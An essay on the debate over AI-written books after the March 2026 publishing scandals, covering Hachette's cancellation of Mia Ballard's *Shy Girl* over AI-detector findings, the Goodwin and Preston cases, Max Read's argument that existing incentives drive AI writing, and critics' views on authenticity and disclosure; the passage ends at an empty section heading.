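# The debate over whether AI-written books are inevitable after the March 2026 publishing scandals

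## The March 2026 scandals that started the debate

On 19 March 2026 Hachette, one of the five largest American trade publishers (the "Big Five"), called off the US release of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, and discontinued the edition it was already selling in Britain. Readers had been saying online for months that AI wrote much of the book. According to The New York Times (2026), it appears to be the first commercial novel that a major publisher has pulled over evidence of AI use. Two more controversies followed within days, over a political book by the British commentator Matt Goodwin and a book review by the critic Alex Preston. By April commentators were arguing over what the scandals meant and whether AI writing in books had become inevitable.

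### Language models, detectors and two kinds of AI use

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces new text in response to instructions. ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text and adjusts itself when it is wrong. It writes a story by making these predictions one after another, and can produce a chapter of a horror novel in about a minute.

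Text is AI-generated when an LLM produced most of the wording. It is AI-assisted when a person worded most of it and used an LLM for research, ideas, editing or parts of the draft. A novelist who asks a chatbot for six possible endings and then writes one of them herself has written an AI-assisted book. If she types in a synopsis and publishes the chapters that come back, the book is AI-generated. The line is harder to draw when an LLM does the editing. A chatbot told to "polish" a manuscript may fix the commas or replace nearly every sentence, so a novel that a person drafted in full can end up AI-generated, and Ballard's defence depends on this possibility.

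An AI detector is software that estimates whether an LLM wrote a text. Developers typically build one by training a program on many samples of human and machine writing until it can sort new samples by patterns in the wording. The program works only from the finished words, so it cannot tell who used a chatbot, or when. It also sometimes labels human writing as AI-generated, an error known as a false positive. Most of the book scandals of 2026 turn on the detector of one company, Pangram. Its co-founder and chief executive, Max Spero, compares it in CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) to the device that tells people from androids in Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*

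### How *Shy Girl* reached Hachette

Ballard, a poet and novelist who lives in Northern California, self-published *Shy Girl* in February 2025, a few months after her first novel, *Sugar*. The heroine, Gia, is out of work and about to lose her flat, so she accepts money from a man she met online to behave as his dog. He imprisons her, and she grows fur and claws and eventually kills him. Fans of violent horror about women's rage took to the book quickly, and *Publishers don’t know how to deal with AI* (Dorn, 2026) reports that it topped Amazon's horror chart that spring.

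Readers began to suspect that AI had written the book soon after it came out. Dorn quotes a Reddit user who, in May 2025, first thought the odd formatting was meant to show a woman losing her mind, then thought "maybe it's entirely AI written." Other readers complained about nonsensical metaphors and repeated phrases. The word "sharp" appears more than 180 times, describing laughter, guilt, shame and a hot shower, among other things.

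Two Hachette imprints, brands within the publishing house that acquire and publish their own lists, took on the novel anyway. Wildfire, part of Hachette's British company Headline, bought it directly from Ballard, without an agent. In June 2025 its commissioning editor praised the book in the trade magazine The Bookseller. Hachette announced on 30 July that Orbit, the other imprint, would publish it in the United States.

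The May post shows that the accusation of AI use was public before Hachette announced the American edition of *Shy Girl* at the end of July, and half a year before the British edition. Thad McIlroy, a publishing consultant who later took the story to the press, writes in *I Had the Literary Scoop of the Year* (2026) that the first accusations appeared five or six months before the announcement. That would put them in February, which is early because the book had only just come out.

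Around the same time, the self-published edition disappeared from Amazon. Readers put this down to the Hachette deal, but Lit Laugh Luv's *A Major Book Release Was Scrapped Due to AI Accusations* also describes a dispute over the cover. Ballard had found the cover picture of a dog on Pinterest and used it without permission. It came from a painting by Whyn Lewis, who asked her to take the book off sale. The dispute had nothing to do with AI, but many readers had already withdrawn their support over it when the bigger accusation came.

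Wildfire released *Shy Girl* in Britain in November 2025. McIlroy later compared both editions and found that Wildfire had copy-edited the text, added a section called "Before: Beverly's Story" and put an extra short story at the back. So at least one person working for the publisher had gone through the prose line by line and either noticed nothing, said nothing, or was ignored. By March 2026 the edition had sold about 1,800 print copies, a small number for such a widely discussed book.

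### The scan and the newspaper inquiry

In January 2026 the YouTube reviewer frankie's shelf posted a critique lasting two hours and forty minutes, titled "i'm pretty sure this book is ai slop". ("Slop" is a disparaging word for content produced in bulk with little care, now mostly with AI.) The reviewer goes through the novel line by line, picking out repeated phrases and similes that don't make sense when examined. McIlroy dates the video to 19 January, while *Shy Girl is a window to the future*, an issue of the publisher Sutherland House's newsletter SHuSH, gives 29 January. The earlier date fits a little better with what happened next, though a long Reddit post from the same month may also have contributed. Either way, the video had more than a million views before the Times published anything.

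Spero heard of the claims and ran the full text through Pangram, which classed 78 percent of it as AI-generated. He posted the result on X on 23 January, according to The Drey Dossier, a Substack newsletter that strongly criticises how everyone treated Ballard. The post drew 2,125 views and 17 likes.

The 78 percent figure measures a share of the text and does not directly measure how likely it is that Ballard used a chatbot. Spero told The New York Times that the book was "largely A.I. generated, or very heavily A.I. assisted", which leaves open the possibility that a person wrote an earlier draft. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that Pangram was the only detector they compared that could accurately detect AI text while keeping false positives to half a percent or less.

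The Drey Dossier pointed out, however, that the PDF in Pangram's report repeatedly carried the web address of OceanofPDF, a site that distributes pirated books. Spero had apparently tested neither Ballard's manuscript nor a copy from Hachette. This is embarrassing for a company that sells literary honesty, but it is less damaging to the result than it sounds, because the software analyzes only the words, and a pirated copy usually has the same words as the original. The score would be off only if someone had altered the text.

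McIlroy ran his own test after an account executive at Pangram mentioned the book to him at the start of February. Hachette's territorial restrictions stopped him from buying the British ebook, so a friend in Austria emailed him a copy. Pangram classed 78.4 percent of this copy as AI-generated, and McIlroy says that two other detectors, Originality and GPTZero, confirmed the result. When The Drey Dossier pressed him, he could not say which retailer the file came from or be certain which edition it was, although his essay describes cutting out bonus material that only the Wildfire edition contains. His Pangram score is within half a point of the other Pangram score, which mainly shows that Pangram is consistent. Originality and GPTZero are a better check, but McIlroy gives no figures for them, and he adds that even three such reports should serve "only for guidance, not as proof of guilt".

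McIlroy then offered the story to the Times. By his account, an editor at its Book Review told him that an industry consultant could not write it, gave it to the reporter Alexandra Alter, and assured him that the paper would name him as the source. Alter first emailed him on 6 February, and they stayed in touch for about five weeks. The articles quote him as an expert but do not mention that he brought the paper the story. SHuSH supports his account, but its author is a friend of his and relies largely on his essay, so it adds little independent support. McIlroy's account is probably right in outline, since it includes names and dates that the people involved could easily dispute. SHuSH also argues that frankie's shelf deserves the real credit, because the story was on YouTube long before the Times had it.

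The Drey Dossier takes a darker view of the same facts. A Pangram sales employee passed a tip to a consultant who had known Pangram's founder for years, the consultant sent the book to Pangram for testing, and the Times published the resulting number. The newsletter calls this a pipeline but doesn't say that anyone planned it. Pangram stood to gain from the publicity, but Reddit users had voiced the same suspicion eight months before Spero ran his scan. The Times also did some checking of its own. It put passages through several detectors and found gaps in logic, too many melodramatic adjectives and a habit of listing things in threes. These features are common in chatbot prose but also in bad human prose, so they are weaker evidence alone than alongside the scans.

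### The cancellation and Ballard's defence

The Times presented its evidence to Hachette on Wednesday 18 March. On Thursday the company said it was dropping the book, and by that afternoon the novel was gone from Amazon and Hachette's website. The Drey Dossier places both the approach and the cancellation on the Thursday, but the newspaper is in a better position to know when it contacted Hachette. The American edition was weeks away. In most accounts it was due in April, while Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026) gives 19 May.

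Hachette said it had decided after a lengthy and thorough analysis. SHuSH observed that such an analysis would be hard to complete in twenty-four hours. Either the analysis was quick, or it began before the Times called, which would mean Hachette kept selling the British edition after it had become worried. Rachel Noorda, a researcher on the book industry, told Publishers Weekly that the company became concerned only after reviewers and readers pushed back, and that such decisions tend to reflect a market position more than a purely ethical one.

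Hachette's spokeswoman also said the company requires authors to attest that their work is original and asks them to disclose whether they use AI. She did not say Ballard had broken either rule. Counter Craft's *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel*, published the next day, said Hachette had cancelled the book because the author used LLMs to write it, which is a stronger claim than any in the statement it quotes.

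In an email to the Times late on Thursday night, Ballard denied using AI to write the novel and said that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had used it. Publishers Weekly calls this person a friend and says the editor used AI without Ballard's knowledge. Ballard said that she was pursuing legal action against the editor and so could not go into detail. In January, according to Lit Laugh Luv, she had replied to the YouTube video in a comment, since deleted, that she had not used AI herself but could not guarantee that an editor had not. The two statements are compatible if she found out more in between.

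Her explanation is possible. Wildfire built its edition on the self-published one, so an editor's AI wording would have carried over, and a detector can't show whether the author or an editor used the chatbot. The amount of AI wording makes her explanation harder to believe, though, because an editor who tidied a few paragraphs would not produce a score of 78 percent. The editor would have had to run most of the novel through a chatbot, and Ballard would have had to publish the result without noticing, or without minding, how many of her sentences had changed. Dated early drafts would do much to settle the question. The other evidence readers found is weaker. Some pointed to chatbot phrasing in her answers to an interview with the website Bookstr, but even if they were right, that would show little about who worded the novel.

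Ballard concedes that someone used AI on the book but denies that it was her. The public evidence does not establish who did it or how much of her own draft survived. She told the Times that her mental health was at an all-time low and that "my name is ruined for something I didn't even personally do". Lit Laugh Luv reports that many of the attacks on her were openly racist and sexist. She told The Drey Dossier that the Times first contacted her on 19 March, the day the story ran. McIlroy had not approached her because he could reach her only through Hachette, and doing so would have given the story away. He has since written that Hachette "threw Ballard under the bus" and could have published the book with a clear advisory, leaving readers to judge.

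Other writers were angry that a book had skipped the usual selection process because of its Amazon ranking. Most first-time novelists spend months or years looking for an agent, revising for the agent, and waiting for editors to decide. Dorn quotes hopeful authors on Reddit who had put up with all this because the industry told them it was so discerning. They thought the book was obviously the work of ChatGPT.

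### The Goodwin and Preston cases

Within days, the argument over AI use had spread beyond fiction to Matt Goodwin's *Suicide of a Nation*, a work of political argument. The distinction between AI-generated and AI-assisted text matters in a different way for such a book. Someone who enjoyed a horror novel may feel cheated on learning that a chatbot worded it, but the story hasn't changed. Readers of a political book also rely on its quotations and sources, and an author who words every sentence himself can still go wrong by trusting an LLM with the research. Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026) recounts how, in May 2026, readers found citations in Steven Rosenbaum's book on AI and truth that chatbots had invented or that looked fabricated. An accusation of "AI use" could refer to the wording or the research, so the row over Goodwin's book is not evidence that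 an LLM wrote it.

The facts of Alex Preston's case are simpler. The Times dropped him as a reviewer because an AI tool he had used carried material from a Guardian review into his own. Anyone can check this without an AI detector by comparing the two reviews. It also makes little difference whether his piece counts as AI-generated or AI-assisted, because the problem was that it contained another person's wording, whereas *Shy Girl* was accused of containing a lot of text that no person had written.

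This was also awkward because it happened at the newspaper whose questions had ended Ballard's deal. In the same weeks, The Atlantic ran a story about undisclosed AI use in the opinion pages of major news publications, including the Times. SHuSH remarked that newspapers' AI policies were about as vague as book publishers'.

The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* quotes the novelist Lincoln Michel as saying that everyone in publishing knew such a scandal would hit sooner or later. One can accept that and still think publishers will learn to keep such books out. McIlroy went further when he told The New York Times about the prospect of more AI-written books slipping past editors at the big houses: "It's not merely inevitable. We're in the midst of it." In his own essay, he expects authors, publishers and readers to end up accepting that AI had a hand in most new books,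 with authors vouching that they take responsibility for the words instead of swearing that the words are original. Dorn wants publishers to hire back the staff they have cut and learn to spot the work of ChatGPT, which is advice worth giving only if AI-written books are not yet inevitable.

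## Max Read's argument that AI writing follows from existing incentives

McIlroy called AI-written books inevitable because he thought they had already arrived, whereas Max Read used the word to discuss what caused AI writing to spread. Read, who has worked in digital media for 17 years, wrote about the scandals in his newsletter, Read Max, in early April 2026. In *Is ubiquitous A.I. writing "inevitable"?*, he argued that online publishing had rewarded fast, cheap writing for years before chatbots were available, so nobody should be surprised that AI text is spreading.

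### The journalists in Read's examples

Read mentions *Shy Girl* and the reviewer whom the Times dropped, but he spends more time on journalists who use AI openly, such as Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at the business magazine Fortune. According to a Wall Street Journal profile by Isabella Simonetti, Lichtenberg had written more than 600 stories since rejoining Fortune in July 2025, many of them with AI. AI-assisted stories brought in nearly 20 percent of the magazine's web traffic in the second half of that year, and he wrote most of them. *This Fortune journalist is cranking out content using AI* (Roush, 2026) quotes Simonetti's description of his process. When news breaks, Lichtenberg often uploads a press release or an analyst's note to an AI tool, has it write an article, then edits and quickly publishes the result.

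The Journal calls these stories AI-assisted, but "AI-generated" may be more accurate if the tool writes most of an article before Lichtenberg works on it. His boss, Alyson Shontell, told the Journal that most of the stories are at least half his own. Lichtenberg explained that figure to Simon and Adami in *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties*, saying that the AI gathers quotes and statistics and that about half of everything else should be his, in voice and interpretation. Neither he nor Shontell says how to measure that share.

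Alex Heath, a technology reporter who publishes independently on Substack, works differently. Wired's *Meet the Tech Reporters Using AI*, which Read quotes at length, describes him dictating his ideas to an AI agent, a program that can carry out a series of tasks by itself. The agent runs on Claude and has access to his email, calendar, interview transcripts, notes and past articles, along with instructions that include "10 commandments" for writing like Alex Heath. It writes the first draft, and Heath then spends up to half an hour asking for revisions and writes some parts himself. He says he now spends 30 to 40 percent less time writing. He told Wired that after going out on his own he realised "I need AI to help with the volume". Read doesn't quote this remark, although it supports his argument better than anything he does quote.

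The third journalist, Kevin Roose, was a technology columnist at The New York Times and was working on a book about the race to build AI, the only book among these examples. He set up a team of Claude agents to help edit it, with a "Master Editor" in charge of others that checked facts or compared the prose with his usual style. Wired reports that Roose still had human editors and wrote the book himself, because he thought he wrote better than the models and because he liked writing.

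### Faults that came before AI

Read mainly noticed how ordinary these stories sounded. Newspapers had fired plagiarists before, and people used to complain about how much bloggers wrote, much as they now complain about Lichtenberg. Heath had rebuilt the rewrite desk, the newsroom team that turned stories phoned in by reporters into articles for the next day's paper. Several veteran journalists had made the same comparison when talking to Wired. Lichtenberg likes such precedents too. He told Simon and Adami that when he was at Bloomberg, some staff had the job of finding the earnings-per-share figure in a company's press release as fast as possible. They could eventually do it in about five seconds, but then software did it in a millisecond and they moved on to checking the software's work.

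Read gives an economic explanation for the resemblance. Many online publications came to depend on Facebook and other platforms' feeds for readers. An advertising-funded site earns about the same from a visit whether the article took ten minutes or ten weeks to produce, so the cheapest way to earn more is to publish more. Read says that for a decade, with few exceptions, online journalists have had to put speed, volume and attention ahead of quality. A publication with a strong sense of what it stands for can resist to some extent, but he thinks the pressure towards slop was enormous well before AI. He also thinks inaccuracy, misinformation, plagiarism and hack work were widespread in the early days of blogging. Facebook's News Feed then made them worse.

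Read's essay originally said that Lichtenberg worked at Forbes. When Lichtenberg wrote in to correct him, Read added a note saying that accuracy is a problem for writers with or without AI.

The history shows that these faults existed before AI, but it doesn't show whether AI has made them more common, which is what most people complaining about AI want to know. The Preston case also differs from older plagiarism because an AI tool can put another critic's material into a review without the reviewer noticing, whereas a reviewer who copies from The Guardian himself knows he is copying.

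### Two meanings of "inevitable"

Read discusses the word "inevitable" after citing a Guardian op-ed by the novelist Stephen Marche, who says that AI "is here to stay". Read thinks such remarks annoy critics of AI for good reason, and he mostly sides with the critics. He writes that no technology is inevitable in the sense that nobody can oppose it, and that AI certainly isn't inevitable on the grounds that it is an obviously superior new way of doing things.

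Read does accept a weaker sense of inevitability, in which an outcome is inevitable if it follows directly from the logic of the system that produced it. High-volume blogs and the Facebook pages that published fake news were inevitable in this sense. They spread because they suited a system that paid for attention, not because they were good. Read thinks AI-generated text suits the same system, which is why he calls AI inevitable "precisely because it's not revolutionary".

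His earlier essays help explain why he is so sure that quality has little to do with it. *Will A.I. writing ever be good?* takes up an argument by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert about why chatbot prose is so mediocre. Read says no company has really tried to build a model that writes very well, because too few people would pay for one. We therefore don't know whether a program that predicts likely words can only produce clichés, as is commonly claimed. Lambert's example is GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that wrote slightly better prose than others. OpenAI withdrew it almost at once because it was slow and too expensive to run.

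Read thinks most professional writing is mediocre for the same reason. A distinctive voice takes time, education and editing, and there usually isn't enough demand to pay for them. He compares chatbot prose to the smooth, knowing blurbs at the front of magazines, which overworked editors had to produce in large quantities. Magazines also published New Journalism and Hannah Arendt's reporting on the Eichmann trial, but he attributes those more to the industry's culture than to any financial need. He adds that a world where an AI produced great novels would be better than ours, because enough people would have to want great novels to make training that AI worthwhile.

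That last step is doubtful. A company could end up with a model that writes good novels without trying to, if the model's prose improves along with its other abilities. Roose told Wired that he expects AI models to become better than him at everything eventually. Read sees no technical barrier, so his claim that AI won't win on quality depends on what companies currently choose to pay for, and that could change quickly.

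### What follows if feeds are to blame

Read wants writers and politicians to diagnose the problem correctly before they organise against it, though he says he isn't trying to defend AI as innocent. If slop is a "feed" problem before it is an AI problem, he writes, the solutions are "likely somewhat different". He doesn't say what they are, but his argument implies changing which posts the feeds promote or what publishers pay writers for. A website that bans chatbots but still demands the same number of posts will get bad posts from tired people.

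His second conclusion is less welcome to AI's critics. Lichtenberg and Heath use AI because it gets them what they want. If the tools solve a real problem, even a debased one such as producing more content regardless of accuracy, they are harder to describe as a scam or as something Silicon Valley has forced on everyone.

The diagnosis goes back to Read's *What is "slop," exactly?*, which he wrote after the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster made "slop" its 2025 word of the year. Merriam-Webster ties the word to AI, but he points out that until early 2024 people online used it for low-effort content of any origin. He proposes that slop is whatever its makers have optimised so completely for easy production and consumption that it has no character left. Examples include formulaic film scripts and crossover cars that all look the same. Chatbot prose also qualifies, because companies finish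 training a model by having human reviewers grade its answers and then adjusting it towards the answers they grade highly, which tend to be safe, pleasant and bland. On this view, generative AI is a product of an existing culture of slop.

New Statesman's critic made a similar argument about fiction in May, after readers suspected that AI had written "The Serpent in the Grove", Jamir Nazir's story for the Commonwealth Prize. The critic's article, *Don’t blame AI for bad writing* (2026), argues that the endless dispute over who or what wrote the story is beside the point. That is a reasonable way to review a story, but it is less helpful for deciding whether its author deserved a prize.

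Feeds can't explain all AI writing, though. In a footnote to *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read observes that paying customers want smooth paragraphs from a chatbot "for their cover letters and book reports". Students don't write book reports for a feed. People would use AI for a good deal of writing even if Facebook had never existed, and better feeds wouldn't change that.

### The reply from near-zero cost

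The best objection came from one of Read's subscribers, who agreed with him about incentives but not that AI writing is continuous with what came before. In a comment under the essay, the subscriber argued that the ability to produce "infinite bullshit for zero marginal cost" is significant. Marginal cost is the cost of making one more of something. A publisher who wanted a thousand bad articles in 2010 had to pay people to write them, and the wage bill limited how many were worth having. LLMs mostly remove that limit.

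Read's main examples don't show this very well. Lichtenberg's six hundred stories between July and late March come to about three per working day, which is a lot for one person but not impossible. He told Simon and Adami that he is the last human to judge every word and that he checks the numbers and quotes, sometimes until his brain gets tired. As long as he does that, each Fortune story still takes some of his time. Heath welcomes his saving of 30 to 40 percent, but it is far below 100 percent.

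The objection fits better where nobody takes such care. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) investigates Brown Brothers Media, which bought legitimate news sites and turned them into content farms with AI, fake writers and plagiarism. The brothers say the sites get 50 million page views a month. Read could fairly cite this as confirmation, since the business depends on clicks just as the fake news pages did. It also supports his critic, because in 2010 the brothers would have had to hire a great many writers to do the same.

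The effort AI saves matters even more for books. A competent blogger could always rewrite a press release in less than an hour, so a chatbot saves little time. A novel used to take months or years, which kept most people who only wanted quick money from writing one. LLMs have removed that obstacle. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* reports research which found that AI-assisted books are already flooding the market and diluting sales. The old incentives could not have caused this alone, because people wanted easy money from novels long before 2022.

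Read had anticipated some of this. He calls AI "a big deal within a bigger deal" and asks whether it is transforming the media system or supercharging it. In the essay on slop, he considered a Bluesky user's suggestion that slop is a substitute, at little or no marginal cost, for something people value. He found this helpful because it brought back the idea of cheapness, but he kept his own definition because it reveals more about how people consume slop. The subscriber's point makes "not revolutionary" hard to defend, but it doesn't weaken Read's forecast, because anyone who already had a reason to publish cheap text has a stronger one when the text costs almost nothing.

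### From websites to books

Read based his account on online journalism, where readers click on free articles and soon forget them. Book readers pay for a novel, spend several evenings on it, and may never buy that author again if they feel cheated. Publishers also choose a few manuscripts out of many and pay people to edit them. These differences should weaken the incentive to produce writing quickly and in large amounts.

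However, some of it has been weakening for years. *Content Machines* (Brouillette, 2026) examines how writing for platforms and social media such as Wattpad and TikTok has reshaped publishing. Defector's *‘Content Machines’ Asks The Right Questions About Publishing In The Platform Era* (2026) explains that Brouillette, a literary scholar, calls such platforms "technologies of precarity" because they make work in publishing less secure. Writers of romance and young adult fiction do most of their own marketing, often unpaid and with no prospect of an advance. A writer in that position has much the same problem as Heath. She has no staff, and readers will hear of her only if she keeps posting and publishing.

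*Shy Girl*, the book that started the argument, took this platform route from self-publication and Amazon's charts to Hachette, and neither selection nor copy-editing stopped it. Read's account fits the book fairly well until Hachette bought it. It fits less well after that, because the British edition sold modestly and Hachette lost the book and suffered considerable embarrassment.

Readers had much to do with that outcome. In a passage Read quotes, Marche says that readers and editors apparently didn't mind the AI in *Shy Girl* until someone pointed it out. Another commenter under Read's essay objected that readers were the ones who pointed it out. The commenter is right about the order of events, but plenty of other people had already bought the book and enjoyed it. A publisher deciding whether to risk an AI-written novel needs to know how many readers there are of each kind. The exposure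 also depended on YouTube's feed, without which the frankie's shelf video would hardly have found such a large audience.

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, drew a distinction for Wired that may apply to books better than anything in Read's essay. He thinks readers who pay for information will care less that AI did most of the writing, but that using AI for the whole thing looks shoddy when they pay for voice and argument. People buy a guide to tax forms for the information and a literary novel for the voice. Genre fiction is harder to place, because some of its readers want a particular author and others want another book like the last one.

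Writers under similar pressure don't all have AI write their text. Roose said AI tools had taken two or three years off the work on his book, but he still wrote it himself. Entis, a writer for the newsletter Every, asked him and four other professionals where they use AI and found no approach that suits everyone, because a tool that helps one writer think more clearly makes another's prose worse. An incentive to work faster is therefore a reason to expect authors to use AI for something, but it's weaker evidence that they will have AI write their books.

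### Whether incentives can change

Read's argument supports only the claim that AI writing is likely to spread unless the incentives change, though "it follows from the incentives" sounds more final. He expects an organised response and wants it to aim at the right target, which would be pointless if nothing could alter the result. His two precedents, blogs and fake news pages, did spread, but they are easy to pick in hindsight. To know how reliable this sort of prediction is, one would also have to count the things that platforms rewarded and that never caught on.

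Incentives are already shifting, though not all in the same direction. Platformer's *Notes on the third era of slop* reports that some platforms are turning against AI-generated content while others embrace it. LinkedIn has introduced a button labelled "Seems Like AI Slop", according to 404 Media's *AI Slop*. The button addresses the problem in the feed, as Read would want, but users flag posts for seeming AI-generated rather than for being bad. It will discourage people from posting slop only if LinkedIn shows flagged posts to fewer readers.

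Employers and publishers can also penalize AI use. Wired forbids its staff to use AI for writing or editing, the Times dropped Preston, and Hachette's cancellation gave novelists who use chatbots a reason to worry. These penalties are incentives too, but Read gives them little weight because he treats the scandals mainly as evidence of the pressure to use AI.

In his essay on quizzes, Read argues that people want to prefer human writing. When texts are labelled, they favour whichever one is labelled human, even if an AI wrote it. He expects taste to shift as chatbots improve, perhaps towards clumsier prose, because readers will value whatever style they associate with people. A publisher could make money from the preference for human writing, which would counter the incentives he describes in April.

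But he also thinks most people can't tell the difference. On 1 May Read re-ran "People prefer A.I. art because people prefer bad art", a 2024 essay prompted by a quiz about images. In it he argued that the quiz proved little, but that people probably can't identify AI art and probably like it better. If the same is true of novels, a preference for human authors affects sales only when buyers know who wrote the book. An author who passes off a chatbot's prose as her own also benefits from that preference until someone finds out.

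## Dominic Green and other critics on what the scandals mean

Read asked what had caused the spread of AI writing, while most other commentators asked how much harm it does and whether anyone can prevent it. In a commentary that April, Dominic Green, a historian and Washington Examiner columnist, counted three AI-writing scandals in little over a week, with *Shy Girl* as his central example.

Green returned to AI in June with *Degenerative AI* (2026), which discusses an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini that a human's "primary value" now lies in checking facts, editing and "applying contextual strategy" to AI-generated material. Apart from "contextual strategy", whose meaning is unclear, this is roughly how Lichtenberg works at Fortune. Green, by contrast, said in Hillsdale Collegian's *Q&A* (2023) that he starts everything with pen and paper, also uses a typewriter, and thinks writers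 should have as little as possible to do with electronic devices.

The three scandals were exposed suddenly, but they had been developing for longer. Ballard had put *Shy Girl* on sale thirteen months before Hachette dropped it, and readers had been complaining for most of that time. In *Why LLMs Ruin Everything*, Sam Leith, the literary editor of The Spectator, borrows the old joke about going bankrupt "gradually, then suddenly". He remembers a steady stream of stories about students cheating on essays and lawyers filing briefs full of fabrications, then a long argument over training data, and then several book scandals at once. He had expected AI to reach the review pages eventually, but was surprised that the culprit was Alex Preston, an acquaintance whose criticism he admires and who had made his name long before ChatGPT. Leith thinks the shortcut must be very tempting if someone that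 good will risk his place at The New York Times for it.

The critics made three claims that are easy to confuse: that AI-written books are bad, that passing them off as human work is dishonest, and that people can still stop them. Someone can believe any one of these without the others, and few of the critics argue for all three.

### Are the books bad?

*Book publishers must fight back against AI* (The Spectator Australia, 2026) is the harshest about the prose, calling AI writing "God-awful". The columnist finds little humour and no originality in it, but thinks its fatal flaw is a lack of vulnerability, because people are a mess and readers identify with that.

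Readers can judge a writer's vulnerability only from the text. Rachel Meghan, a critic who calls herself "an avid AI hater", praised *Shy Girl* on the review site NetGalley and again in the horror magazine Rue Morgue. She learned about the AI accusation from the Times, according to The Human2AI's *A critic gave five stars to an AI-generated novel without knowing it* (2026). Other readers were less enthusiastic but not hostile. Westenberg's *The AI writing witchhunt is idiotic* gives the novel's Goodreads average as 3.51 stars from almost 5,000 ratings and calls it an ordinary debut.

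The New Statesman's critic, writing about "The Serpent in the Grove", agrees that such prose is bad but blames the people who reward it. One of the competition's judges, Sharma Taylor, had praised the story's "voice of restraint and quiet authority", and the critic concludes that Britain's literary establishment has forgotten what makes writing good. If prize judges like such prose, its faults won't keep AI out of publishing, as some people hope they will.

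The novelist Lionel Shriver concedes more than any of these critics. In *We've already given up on novels*, Shriver (2026) says publishing has always been full of slop written by people. Most genres follow formulas, and she thinks a computer could easily produce "romantasy", a popular mix of romance and fantasy, for less money. Even literary fiction has its rules, and she suspects authors are edgy partly because LLMs have shown how mechanical their art is. She doesn't want to protect their jobs, and says novelists should accept redundancy if the world no longer needs them. She cares most about whether the books are any good. If a machine's novel were indistinguishable from one that took ten years to write, she doesn't see why readers should be put off.

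Two other things depress her. The first is that AI fiction implies the human imagination has finished its work, leaving literature as a fixed stock of books from which machines produce minor variations. The second is that AI text in novels doesn't matter very much, she thinks, because novels themselves don't matter very much. She expects talented young people to give up on fiction, more because so few people read it than because of AI. Yet she ends with a good argument for the novel, which is that it can let the reader look out from inside a character's mind, while film audiences look at characters from the outside. That makes it strange to hand novels over to a machine that she believes has no mind.

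Leith sees the same decline in reading but draws a nearly opposite conclusion. He calls the prestige that books still have among people who hardly open them "bookiness." He thinks Matt Goodwin put his argument into a book, with footnotes and quotations from famous authors, as a clumsy tribute to real scholarship. Chatbots offer the same prestige by letting people seem to have read the books they cite. But the more reading and writing chatbots do, the less anyone will admire either, so Leith compares LLMs to a parasite that may kill its host.

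*Shy Girl* fits Leith's account better than Shriver's. Far more people watched the YouTube video attacking it than bought the British edition in print. A public that had stopped caring about novels would not have spent so long on one that few people had bought. Some of those viewers probably just enjoy a scandal, but this scandal depended on the idea that a novel should be written by a person.

### Writing as a contract

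An essay in UnHerd on the Goodwin and Preston cases makes the fullest argument that the wrong lies in the deception. Its author, a former university teacher, accepts AI as one research tool among others if the writer checks the sources, but objects to letting it write the text because that makes the computer a ventriloquist and the writer its dummy.

The essayist explains why with an example from marking students' work. University policy on plagiarism required examiners to estimate the mark an essay would have earned if the student had written all of it, then deduct something. An examiner who ignored the plagiarised passages had only fragments to mark. One who counted them gave more credit to a student who had copied heavily from Wittgenstein than to one who had copied a little from Alain de Botton. The essayist thinks both methods fail because marking assumes that an essay expresses a single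 point of view, so its insights and contradictions should come from the author's own thinking. The essayist argues that professional writers owe their readers at least as much, and that a covert collaboration with a machine therefore can't be good in parts.

On this view, it hardly matters whether Pangram's figure for *Shy Girl* was 78 percent or 20, or whose words the AI supplied. Preston told Leith that he had written a draft that was too short, asked an AI tool to "expand and smooth" it, and failed to see that it had added lines from The Guardian. Leith believes him but doesn't think this excuses him. The UnHerd essayist suspects that Preston did see sentences he hadn't written and didn't know whose they were. The essayist is more convincing, because whatever Preston noticed, he had asked for extra words and meant to publish them under his own name.

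The case against Goodwin is less certain. The essayist calls the two men's conduct equally unforgivable and suspects that commentators went easier on Preston because they dislike Goodwin's politics. Leith wonders whether he did this himself. But Goodwin insists that no chatbot wrote any part of his book and that the errors are his own. If he is telling the truth, he was careless with his sources, which is bad in an academic but doesn't break a contract about who wrote the book.

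Some people defend AI writing by saying that readers often can't tell the difference. The essayist responds by comparing it to art forgery, where a skilful fake may look powerful until people learn the truth and see a poor imitation. Shriver would presumably ask what had changed in the picture. Nothing has, but people who buy a painting care who painted it, and a forger deceives them about that. The comparison supports only an objection to deception, though, since a copy sold as a copy isn't a forgery. A novel with "written by Claude" on the cover might be dreary, but it wouldn't mislead readers about who wrote it.

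Another defence is that all speech is ventriloquism, because everyone picks up phrases from other people and half forgets where they came from. The essayist replies that if this were true, "parroting" and "plagiarising" could not work as criticisms, since there would be no ordinary speech to contrast them with. This refutes the general claim but doesn't settle when using someone else's words is cheating, since editors often add sentences to novels and nobody thinks the novelist has cheated.

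Westenberg supports this point with the example of Alexandre Dumas, who published around 100,000 pages, more than even his defenders thought one man could write. In 1845 a pamphleteer accused him of running a novel factory. Dumas sued for libel and won, although nobody really disputed that he had help. So readers have long accepted books written by several people under one famous name. Still, the pamphleteer must have expected his public to be shocked, and Dumas minded enough to go to court. Shared authorship seems to be honest when readers know about it or wouldn't feel cheated if they did. Readers expect a novel to have had an editor but don't yet expect a chatbot, though that could change.

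If so, the obvious remedy is to tell them. An essayist in Fortune (2026) proposes a "proof of sweat", a statement of where the ideas came from, what AI did, and what thinking the human did. Shriver also mentions labels, as a matter of truth in advertising. The objection is that honesty puts people at a disadvantage. In another Fortune essay (2026), a painter and memoirist who has openly used AI complains that publishers escape blame by saying they didn't know. Bloomsbury, for example, put an AI-generated stock image on the cover of a Sarah J. Maas novel and said it had been unaware. As long as claiming ignorance is safer than disclosing AI use, publishers have a reason not to ask about it, and authors have a reason not to tell them.

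### Bartz on trust and false accusations

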